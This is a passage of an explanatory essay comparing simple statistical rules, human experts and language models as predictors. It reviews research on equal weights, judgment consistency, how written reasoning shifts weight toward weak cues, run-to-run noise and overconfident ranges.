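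The grade predictions in Dawes's table show how estimating weights from few cases can reduce accuracy. With 90 students and ten cues, the regression weights reached a correlation of 0.69 on the students used to fit them but only 0.57 on others, while equal weights reached 0.60. The data on psychosis and neurosis covered 861 patients and 11 cues, or about 78 patients per cue. There the regression did as well on new patients as on those used to fit it, and its correlation of 0.46 was much better than the 0.34 for equal weights.

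Dawes suggests that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before it beats equal weights on new cases. The number depends on how predictable the outcome is and how much the cues overlap. An employer with five cues and 40 past hires would therefore probably predict better by adding up the scores than by fitting weights to them.

### Consistency in hiring

Each random rule in Dawes's experiments applied the same weights to every case. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, separated the effect of this consistency from that of good weights. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

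Yu and Kuncel ran two simulations, each repeated 10,000 times, in which they combined the seven ratings using random positive weights. In one, they drew a single set of weights and applied it to every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate. The table gives the correlations with job performance. For the random weights, these are averages over the repetitions.

| Sample | New random weights for each candidate | Psychologists' overall rating | Same random weights for all | Equal weights | Regression, same cases |
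|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company, 231 candidates | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Food retailer, 195 candidates | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Food retailer, 421 candidates | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for all candidates beat the psychologists in 77% of the repetitions at the financial company and in every repetition at the food retailer. Changing the weights from candidate to candidate cut the weights' accuracy by about half. At the retailer, the psychologists were on average about as accurate as these changing weights, even though the psychologists may also have known things about the candidates that the seven ratings did not cover.

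This is strong evidence that consistency matters, but it may exaggerate how inconsistent any one psychologist was. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to measure each one's consistency, so they pooled the ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample. If some were harsher than others, the pooled correlation would fall even if each was perfectly consistent. The regression figures are also too high, because Yu and Kuncel tested the weights on the same candidates they had used to fit them. And all the successful rules depended on the psychologists' own ratings of the seven qualities.

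### Sums in a world that is not a sum

A weighted sum can predict grades or illnesses well even if they don't really result from adding things up, as long as each cue points in the same direction whatever the values of the others. For example, a higher test score might raise a hard-working student's expected grade more than a lazy student's, but it shouldn't lower either.

The ellipses in Dawes's table are an extreme example. Experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size (i), shape (j) and grayness (k), using the formula ij + jk + ik. Every term multiplies two cues, so the effect of each cue depends entirely on the others. Yet adding the three cues produced a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while people who were told the right answer after every trial reached only 0.84.

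Errors in measuring the cues also favor weighted sums. Dawes considers a rule under which an outcome happens only if two qualities are both above a cutoff. On a graph with one quality on each axis, the region where the outcome happens has a sharp corner. If the measurements contain errors, a person who scores just above both cutoffs may actually be below one of them, and a very high score on one quality now matters when the other is borderline. The best boundary becomes a curve, and as the errors grow it gets closer to a straight line, which is the boundary a weighted sum produces. If the records of two symptoms are poor, an expert may be right that the symptoms matter only in combination and still predict no better than a sum.

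### Recht's argument from averages

Dawes explains why a crude sum predicts almost as well as a carefully fitted one. Recht's argument is more general, and a short derivation shows why scoring by averages favors statistical rules of any kind.

Recht starts by grouping together people whose data are identical. Call one group's data x, the number of people in it nₓ, and the share of them who have the outcome qₓ. Because a predictor who has only these data can't tell the members of a group apart, everyone in the group gets the same prediction, p(x). The average score over all N people is then:

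average score = Σ (nₓ / N) · [qₓ·S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ)·S(p(x), 0)]

Here S is the scoring function, and the sum runs over all the groups. The square brackets contain the group's rate but no information about any individual, so the best prediction for each group depends only on that rate and S. For the Brier score, the best prediction is the rate itself.

Suppose ten parolees have identical files and three of them violate parole. A statistical rule that predicts 30% for all ten gets a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An examiner who can't tell the men apart but predicts 10% for five of them and 50% for the other five can expect a score of 0.25. But if she has noticed that five of the men still see an old accomplice, gives those five the 50%, and all three violators are among them, she scores 0.13, which is better than the rule.

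In Meehl's version of the comparison, the rule must receive the same fact as the examiner. It can then predict 0% for one group and 60% for the other, which gives 0.12, so the rule again does better than the examiner.

The mathematics is correct, but the formula uses rates that a person could calculate only after all the outcomes were known. A real rule has to estimate them from earlier cases, which works only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The requirement of identical data also excludes many real decisions, such as those doctors make at the bedside.

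The argument also doesn't rule out that a person could predict best. It identifies the best prediction for each group, and a psychiatrist or a language model that gave that prediction would score just as well as an actuary's table. Experiments are needed to show who comes closest in practice, and the lens model studies suggest that people fall short in large part because their judgments are inconsistent.

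Recht's argument also doesn't specifically support simple sums. The ideal table has a separate rate for every combination of cues, which makes it as configural as a rule can be. Burgess couldn't have filled in such a table, because his 21 yes-or-no factors have more than two million possible combinations and he had only 3,000 men. Adding up factors loses some detail, but it left him with 22 possible totals, and enough of those had sizable numbers of men for him to calculate useful rates.

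### When sums fail

Weighted sums do badly when the direction of a cue's effect depends on another cue. Suppose a drug helps patients who have one form of a gene and harms those who have the other form by the same amount. A weighted sum gives the drug the same weight for everyone, so if the two groups are equally large, the best weight is zero. A rule that includes the interaction between drug and gene would predict far better.

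Finding such interactions takes a lot of data. Ten cues form 45 pairs, and a researcher who tests every pair at the usual 5% level can expect about two false discoveries even if no real interactions exist. A researcher with thousands of cases can weed these out by testing them on new data. With only a hundred cases, leaving out a real interaction may do less harm than including several false ones.

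The choice of cues matters much more than the choice of weights. In the example with the test and the interview, equal weights gave an accuracy of 0.64. Adding four unrelated cues that predict nothing would reduce this to 0.37, because each useless cue would have as much influence as the test. Regression with enough cases would shrink the weights of the useless cues toward zero. Similarly, equal weights on all 11 MMPI scales reached 0.34, while Goldberg's five-scale formula reached 0.44, though part of that improvement may be luck, since he had tried so many formulas. Dawes credits experts with knowing which cues to look for and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

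Rules also become less accurate over time. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because people's behavior changes. Medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades, even though they may become ineffective within a few years. With a flat maximum, a moderate change in the best weights does little harm, but the flat maximum doesn't help if a cue stops predicting the outcome or its relationship to the outcome reverses.

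The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how much modern methods could gain from a very large set of cues. The organizers gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method, and many used complex machine learning. The best predictions accounted for only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert was only slightly less accurate.

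The rest of the variation may have come from chance or events the survey missed. But complex methods might have explained more of it with the same variables and a hundred times as many families. The teams could see the age-15 outcomes of only about half the families, so they had roughly six variables for every family they could learn from.

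## How written reasoning shifts weight to poor predictors

People who explain a judgment before making it sometimes weight the cues differently, because some cues are easier to put into words than others. The best-known evidence for this is a strawberry jam experiment that Wilson and Schooler reported in *Thinking too much* (1991).

### Reasons for liking a jam

Forty-nine college students tasted five jams that trained experts had rated from good to bad. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. Then they all rated the jams. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of the students who had written about their majors correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for the students who had analyzed the jams.

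Wilson and Schooler propose that analyzing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. A student may like a jam for a mixture of qualities that she can't easily name, but she can easily write that it is chunky or tart. She then bases her rating on the quality she wrote down. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, which fits this explanation. However, the MIT Press Reader points out that the students may just have wanted to look consistent.

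In another experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons first, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Evaluating everything seemed to do harm in a different way, by making the students' judgments more moderate, so they distinguished less between good and bad courses.

The jam experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. With only five jams, each student's agreement with the experts is a very rough measure, and a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have partly forgotten the early ones. In a first version, five students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more with the experts, but five students are too few to draw a firm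 conclusion. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making," and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledged that a preference that changes after reflection might be better informed.

### Reasons for picking a winner

Basketball games have a recorded outcome, so they are a better test of prediction. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful* describes a 1999 study by the psychologists Halberstadt and Levine, in which self-described experts predicted the winners of eight games in each of two college tournaments. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other followed its gut feelings. The group that listed reasons was right 65.2% of the time, and the group that followed its gut feelings was right 70.4% of the time. The betting market's favorites won 78.1% of the games.

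Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings specific knowledge to mind, such as a player's recent form, and that this knowledge outweighs the teams' overall records. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the experiment covered only 16 games. If the reasons people found happened to favor a few underdogs who lost, the same experiment in another year could have had a different result.

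Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, measured the weights directly. They showed people 64 cartoon faces that differed in six features, such as a straight or crooked nose, and asked how much they liked each one. Half thought about their reasons first. The researchers fitted weighted sums to the ratings and found that thinking about reasons made the weights more variable and less consistent. In the lens model equation, this would lower Rs. The study shows a change in weighting but not a loss of accuracy, because there is no correct answer to how much someone likes a face.

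Giving reasons sometimes helps. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that it made judgments worse on an "intuitive" task but better on an "analytic" one. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, describe a theory that could explain such differences. It holds that reasoning harms people who have practiced a task a lot but lack the words to describe what they have learned, and helps people who know the principles behind it but have little practice. In Leisti and Häkkinen's experiments, people compared photographs with small defects, and explaining their choices made their preferences more stable in the long run.

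It is hard to predict from this theory what would happen with a language model. A model was trained on a lot of writing about why students succeed, so it resembles someone who knows the theory of student success, but it may also have learned patterns from that training that its written reasoning doesn't express.

### Grades predicted from students' habits

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested how nine language models predicted students' grades on a scale from 0 to 10. The models received facts about 500 students from a public dataset, including hours of study, hours of sleep, physical activity and stress level. Study hours were by far the most useful cue and correlated 0.73 with the actual grades, while several other cues had little or no correlation.

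The researchers varied how long the models reasoned. For Anthropic's Claude models and the open-weight models, they combined an instruction such as "think" or "think harder" with a maximum token budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and also tested them without reasoning. OpenAI's models had no setting for that, so the researchers used the low, medium and high reasoning levels. They ran every condition three times. The budgets controlled length only loosely, but all the models wrote more with a larger budget. The researchers measured error with RMSE.

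When the models had no examples of other students' grades, the results were mixed:

| Effect of a larger reasoning budget on the error | Models |
|---|---|
| Error rose | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini |
| Error rose over part of the range | DeepSeek R1 |
| No clear trend | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3, QwQ 32B |
| Error fell | Qwen3-32B |

Longer reasoning clearly hurt three of the nine models. The researchers counted a change as a trend if the RMSE moved by more than 0.05 and the confidence intervals did not overlap. A change of 0.05 is small on a ten-point scale, so a trend in the table could be reliable but too small to matter in practice.

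Gema and colleagues also let the models choose their own reasoning length. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Comparing answers about the same student avoids the problem that harder cases produce longer reasoning. But it can't rule out that a model writes more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. In this version, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer answers.

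To find out why the error rose, the researchers calculated how strongly Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated with each cue. Without reasoning, its predictions followed study hours fairly well. As the reasoning budget grew, they followed study hours less and sleep and stress more. Other models showed similar patterns. This looks like the explanation for the jam experiment. A model can easily write a sensible paragraph about how tiredness and anxiety affect students, and that paragraph can then influence the grade it predicts.

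The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. When the researchers changed the budget, the correlations changed too, so the longer reasoning probably caused the shift. But a correlation between a cue and the predictions isn't quite the same as the weight the model gives that cue. For example, if students who study a lot are also more stressed, a model that used only study hours would still make predictions that correlate with stress. The experiment also doesn't show which sentences in the reasoning mattered. To test that, researchers could delete the paragraph about sleep and see whether the predicted grade changes.

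### What solved examples repair

In another condition, the researchers added 8 or 16 other students and their actual grades to the prompt. Every model's error fell, and for most models the error no longer grew with the reasoning budget. Claude Opus 4's predictions now stayed closely tied to study hours however long it reasoned. In its written reasoning, it found the example students most like the new one and started from their grades.

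Part of the improvement may come from the handful of examples showing the model the average grade at this school and how far grades spread around it. Without them, the model has no basis for estimating whether the average is 6 or 8. This information alone would lower the RMSE, even if the weights stayed the same. The correlations with study hours show that the weights improved too, but not how much of the gain came from them.

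Grades may also be an easy case to correct with examples. When a cue's true correlation with the outcome is 0.73, a random sample of eight students will show a positive relationship about 98% of the time. Parole boards have to work with correlations closer to 0.3. At that level, about a quarter of samples of eight will show a negative relationship, so the examples could mislead a model instead of correcting it.

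### Two cues and three sets of weights

An invented example shows how much a shift in weights can reduce accuracy. Suppose that study hours correlate 0.6 with grades, sleep correlates 0.1 with grades, and study hours and sleep are uncorrelated. The table below uses the accuracy formula from the earlier test and interview example, with 0.1 in place of 0.3. The last column gives the RMSE, √(1 − r²), for predictions with the right average and spread when grades have a standard deviation of one point.

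| Weight on study hours | Weight on sleep | Accuracy (r) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

The best weights are 6 for study hours and 1 for sleep, but ignoring sleep completely barely lowers accuracy. Weighting the two cues equally lowers accuracy from 0.60 to 0.49. If the model gives sleep twice the weight of study hours, accuracy falls to 0.36, and the RMSE is only slightly below 1.00, the RMSE from predicting the average grade for everyone.

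Wrong weights usually do little harm when every cue is reasonably useful, but here one cue is six times as useful as the other. Adding more weak cues lowers accuracy further. A model might write one paragraph each about study, sleep, stress and exercise, and end up weighting all four equally. If the last three each have a correlation of 0.1, its accuracy is 0.45.

The statements in those paragraphs can all be true, since sleep does help a little in this example. But ordinary prose conveys the direction of an effect better than its size. "Sleep also matters for grades" is true whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.6.

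Gema and colleagues found a similar effect when they added irrelevant information to a simple counting task. They told the models something like "You have an apple and an orange," added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant statements, as if all the information had to be used. On standard arithmetic tests, though, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

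### Patterns that are hard to put into words

If written reasoning shifts weight away from cues that are hard to describe, it should do the most harm when the useful pattern is hard to describe. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* by looking for psychology tasks on which thinking aloud makes people perform worse. They predicted that a chain of thought would also make language models perform worse on these tasks if the models shared the limitation that causes trouble for people.

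One task used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for producing strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from one grammar and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. Incorrect strings differed from correct ones by a single letter. Psychologists have found that people can often tell such strings apart without being able to say how. The researchers used 100 grammars and 4,400 strings, and asked each model either to answer directly or to reason first.

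| Model | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues tested eight models with and without a chain of thought. Seven did worse with it, and GPT-4o's loss of 23 points was by far the largest. The paper's headline figure is a 36-point gap between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons. These are different models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

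In another task, the models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups. They guessed each vehicle's group, saw the right answer, and repeated the list until they made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds. One feature predicted the group correctly for 80% of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique color, so a model could get everything right by remembering each color's group. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 rounds to 6.4.

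With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score the 80% feature alone would give. Its input included the right answers from earlier rounds, but it kept returning to the general rule in its reasoning instead of looking them up. If the vehicles had been new, the 80% feature would have been the best available predictor and the colors would have been useless. In that respect the experiment is almost the opposite of the grades experiment, where longer reasoning moved the predictions away from the best general cue.

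The models also had to pick out a face they had just seen from five similar ones. All six models that could process images did worse when they reasoned first, although one model's drop could have been due to chance. The task is based on the finding that people are worse at recognizing a face after describing it, which Schooler (2014), one of its discoverers, calls sometimes difficult to replicate. The models' results don't depend on the human finding, but the difficulty of replicating it weakens the case for using human failures to predict those of models.

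### Choices with many features

Liu and colleagues also chose three tasks where they expected deliberation to hurt people but not models. In one, the model had to judge whether two statements contradicted each other. GPT-4o scored close to chance when it answered directly and over 90% on two of the three sets of statements when it reasoned. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest score when answering directly, lost about five points on the same two sets when it reasoned. In a task about tilting glasses of water, reasoning made no significant difference to any model's performance.

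Choosing an apartment is the task most relevant to prediction, because it involves weighing many features. The researchers wrote four statements for each of 80 features, and GPT-4o rated how each statement would affect an average tenant, from −5 to 5. A model then read descriptions of four apartments and had to pick the one with the highest average rating. When the best apartment's rating was much higher than the others, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 87%. When the ratings were close, reasoning still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 12 percentage points but lowered GPT-4o's by two. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

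A model that goes through every feature does well in the apartment experiment and badly in the grades experiment, probably because the useful information is spread differently. An apartment's score was by definition the average of all 80 ratings, so every feature counted, and common sense was a good guide to how much. In the grades data, one cue contained most of the useful information. A model that has seen no outcomes can't easily tell which kind of problem it has.

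The comparison with people relies on a doubtful claim, that they choose apartments badly after deliberating. This claim comes from experiments in which people saw dozens of facts, each for a few seconds or less, and then either thought about the choice or did a puzzle. In several early studies, those who did the puzzle chose better. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students under the conditions that should have produced the strongest effect, and found no advantage for the puzzle. When they combined the earlier studies, only those with small samples had reported an advantage. So people and models may not differ here in the way Liu and colleagues supposed.

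### Forecasts that get worse with news

New information can shift weights the same way longer reasoning does. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories, from prediction markets, which are websites where people bet on future events. The questions dated from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered once from the question alone and once with up to ten excerpts from news articles published before the question was created. The table shows the number of correct answers without and with news.

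| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 17 → 14 | 17 → 10 | 16 → 11 | 13 → 14 |
| Technology | 17 → 13 | 16 → 12 | 18 → 16 | 17 → 17 |
| Finance | 11 → 14 | 12 → 13 | 10 → 17 | 14 → 15 |
| All six categories | 95 → 92 | 94 → 88 | 99 → 94 | 94 → 99 |

News made three of the models worse at questions about entertainment and technology, and made all four better at questions about finance. Most of these changes were a few questions out of 25, so chance could explain many of them. Over all 150 questions, three models answered three to six fewer correctly with news, and GPT-5, the newest, answered five more correctly.

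The models' written reasoning is more informative than the totals. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model answered no, because the index was struggling to get past 6,000 and only a few trading days were left. After reading headlines about record highs and analysts' higher targets, it switched to yes, which was wrong. On another question, a model read reports that tariffs on China were likely to rise and predicted that they would pass 150% by the end of June, though it had earlier reasoned correctly that governments rarely move so fast. In both cases, the model gave more weight to vivid recent reports than to how often such things happen, much as Halberstadt and Levine suggested basketball fans do.

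A third kind of error came from mistaking the subject of the question, not from how the model weighted predictors. One question was whether applications for MATS, a research training program, would open in March. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered as if the question were about the show.

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news, and its Brier score was 0.40. If a model gives at least 50% probability to the answer it chooses, each right answer scores at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.34. Karkar and Chopra may have scored confidence in "no" as if it were the probability of "yes".

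This experiment changed the information the models had but not how long they reasoned, so it isn't evidence that longer reasoning makes predictions worse. It is closer to Oskamp's experiment, in which the readers also received new facts.

### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in the grades and grammar experiments. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier research on long reasoning for relying on older models and ignoring differences between them. It says some models benefit from long reasoning on hard problems, while others do better with short reasoning. The mixed results for grades fit this view. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the grades experiment with current models, so it is unknown whether these models also shift weight toward sleep and stress.

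Some 2026 models still lose accuracy when they reason more, at least on one language task. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words such as "here" and "now", whose meaning depends on the context. GPT-5.2 became much more accurate with more reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 got slightly worse from its high to its maximum reasoning setting, and Gemini 3 Pro from low to high. For both of these models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across settings.

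Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of cases with known outcomes and asked it to classify new ones without using any tools. In each of 31 datasets, they replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them, varying the number of new columns from one up to the original number. More columns preserved more of the information, and eight standard statistical methods did as well or better as the number grew, but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most of the datasets than always picking the most common outcome.

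The model could read the tables. When the researchers hid the right answer in one of up to 60 columns, it nearly always found and copied it. But it had trouble combining many columns, even with solved examples to learn from. The examples that fixed the grade predictions might therefore work less well with more cues, although the random mixtures also removed any meaning the model could have recognized in a column such as "study hours".

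Garnelo and Czarnecki did this by changing the number of columns, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning makes the problem better or worse. But they also read what the model wrote before it answered. Sometimes it wrote that it was going to guess. At other times it stated a rule for classifying the cases and then made predictions that didn't follow it.

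## Inconsistent answers and overconfident ranges

A model that produces a rule and then doesn't follow it may also give different answers for the same case from one run to the next. A fixed rule such as the Salient Factor Score always gives the same score for the same information. A rule tested on past cases also has a record of errors, which shows how wide a range its predictions need. Language models can give a range for any question, but the true value often falls outside it.

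### One case, different answers

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices returned very different quotes, even though their employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines.

Kahneman later wrote a book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about such inconsistency. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the book, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. If everyone in a family underestimates how long a kitchen renovation will take, their estimates are biased, and if the estimates also differ from one another, they are noisy.

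An organization can measure noise without knowing the right answers. In a noise audit, it has many employees judge the same case separately and then compares their answers. The table combines results from the strategy+business interview *How noisy is your company* and Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*.

| Who judged the same case | Typical difference between two people |
|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters setting a premium | 55% |
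| Claims adjusters setting a payout | 43% |
| Investment analysts valuing a company | 44% |
| Judges choosing a prison sentence | 3.5 years, when the average sentence was 7 years |

The first three rows come from audits at single firms, so other firms may have more or less noise. But the differences are much larger than managers expect. The 828 executives surveyed for the book gave a median estimate of 10% for how much expert judgments would vary.

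People also judge the same case differently at different times. Collins reports in notes on decision-making that when pathologists saw the same biopsy results twice, their two ratings of severity correlated at only 0.63. Programmers who estimated the same project twice gave figures that differed by a median of 71%. In the lens model equation, this inconsistency lowers Rs.

### Repeated runs of one model

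Two runs of a language model on the same file can follow different reasoning and end in different predictions, because the model's software usually picks each token partly at random. Sibony says in the interview that algorithms remove noise because "the machine will churn out the same judgments," which is true of a formula but not of a language model sampled this way.

A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Answers can still vary between runs at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the most probable token. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a model used to grade answers changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, tested several ways of prompting a small OpenAI model and found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They suggest that one cause may be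 how providers' servers group requests, but they did not test this.

One model's answers still usually vary less than those of a group of people. *CogGym* (2026) compared the variation across a model's repeated runs at temperature 1 with the variation between human participants. GPT-5.2 without reasoning varied 72% as much as the people did, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. But the human figure includes differences between people, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model is more consistent than one expert who sees the same case twice.

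### Reasoning effort and consistency

Experiments that changed the effort setting have found small and mixed effects on the consistency of a model's answers. Longer reasoning can help a model catch its mistakes, but it also gives the model more chances to go off track. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three models ten times at each setting and found that higher effort did not reliably reduce either the variation between runs or the error. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured how much a model's recommendations overlapped when a question was repeated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Going from low to high effort moved the overlap from 0.50 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for another, and both changes could be due to chance. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and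 Creativity Support* (2025), GPT-5 rated the same ideas repeatedly, and its ratings matched most often at minimal effort.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a model's error came from inconsistency. On difficult science questions, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced this share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. But among answers to the same question at a fixed budget, the share was much larger for longer answers than for shorter ones, though accuracy was similar. As with the grade predictions, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the small effect of changing the budget is better evidence of how reasoning effort affects consistency.

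Inconsistency also makes it hard to see the effect of effort in a single case. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that models solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. An examiner who runs a prisoner's file once on "low" and once on "high" can't tell whether a change in the predicted risk came from the extra reasoning or would have happened anyway.

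### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose a model estimates what percentage of adults have a certain illness. Its answers are 6 percentage points too low on average, which is its bias (b). Single answers scatter around that average with a standard deviation (σ) of 8 points, which is its noise. If someone averages n independent answers, the RMSE is:

RMSE = √(b² + σ²/n)

| Answers averaged | Bias | Noise | RMSE |
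|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 |

Averaging four answers halves the noise because random errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The bias stays at 6 however many answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers per question from o4-mini. Averaging n answers reduced the variance in proportion to 1/n and did not change the bias.

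Averaging would therefore not correct the error of a model that gives sleep too much weight every time it predicts a student's grade. It could even mislead, because sixteen answers that nearly agree look trustworthy whether or not they are biased.

Different models can share a bias too. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The reliability of the estimates, which would be 1 if repeated runs always agreed, rose from 0.54 for a single run to 0.85 for the average of five, as expected when averaging independent random errors. The models' median answer was 10%, and most answers were close to it. But Kauk warns that the models' judgments are not independent, because they probably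 learned from the same published surveys of experts. Averaging all 241 models would not remove any error they took from those surveys.

### Ranges that miss the truth

A well-calibrated 95% range contains the true value 95% of the time. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' ranges are well calibrated. They asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious, or how common high blood pressure is in a given country. They calculated the correct answers from survey, health and job-market data, choosing figures that were unlikely to appear in any publication. Each model had to give an estimate and a 95% range. Nine models reasoned at low, medium or high effort, and two answered without extended reasoning.

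Depending on the model and effort level, the ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The models without extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the others, so reasoning doesn't seem to cause this. Across the nine reasoning models, higher effort widened the ranges, but not enough to improve coverage significantly, and it had no consistent effect on accuracy.

The table shows six of the models. An estimate of 30% when the truth is 40% counts as an error of 25%.

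| Model | Unanswered, low → high effort | Median error, low | Median error, medium | Median error, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% → 13.2% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% → 22.2% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% → 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% → 10.2% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% → 0% | 15.9% | – | 20.9% |
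| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% → 0% | 5.9% | 25.7% | 24.2% |

The fourfold rise in DeepSeek-Reasoner's error from low to high effort is misleading because the model answered different sets of questions at the two levels. At low effort, it had a budget of 2,000 tokens and usually ran out before it wrote an answer, so it answered only about 45 of the 400 questions, probably the easy ones. At high effort, it answered all 400. Gemini 3 Pro's apparent decline probably has a similar cause. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that a model answered at every effort level.

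GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception to the finding that effort made little difference. Its median error fell by almost half from low to medium effort, but improved little more at high effort. Unanswered questions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the model answered slightly more questions at medium effort than at low. Even so, its ranges contained the true value only 20% of the time overall.

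The models also shared a bias toward low estimates. On questions from an American health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. As a result, for conditions that affect more than half of people, the models were closer to the truth than a constant answer of 50% only 57.8% of the time. Averaging repeated answers would do little to correct this, since most of the errors are in the same direction.

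### Effort and stated confidence

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 178 statistics on health, jobs and company finance. They asked models for a probability distribution for each statistic, then compared the accuracy of its average with that of an estimate from a few real cases drawn from the data. Most models were about as accurate as an estimate from five cases, or less accurate. Changing o4-mini's reasoning effort made little difference to its accuracy or calibration. A model's confidence indicated its accuracy on the health questions, but not reliably on the others. The models were overconfident about health and finance but underconfident about jobs.

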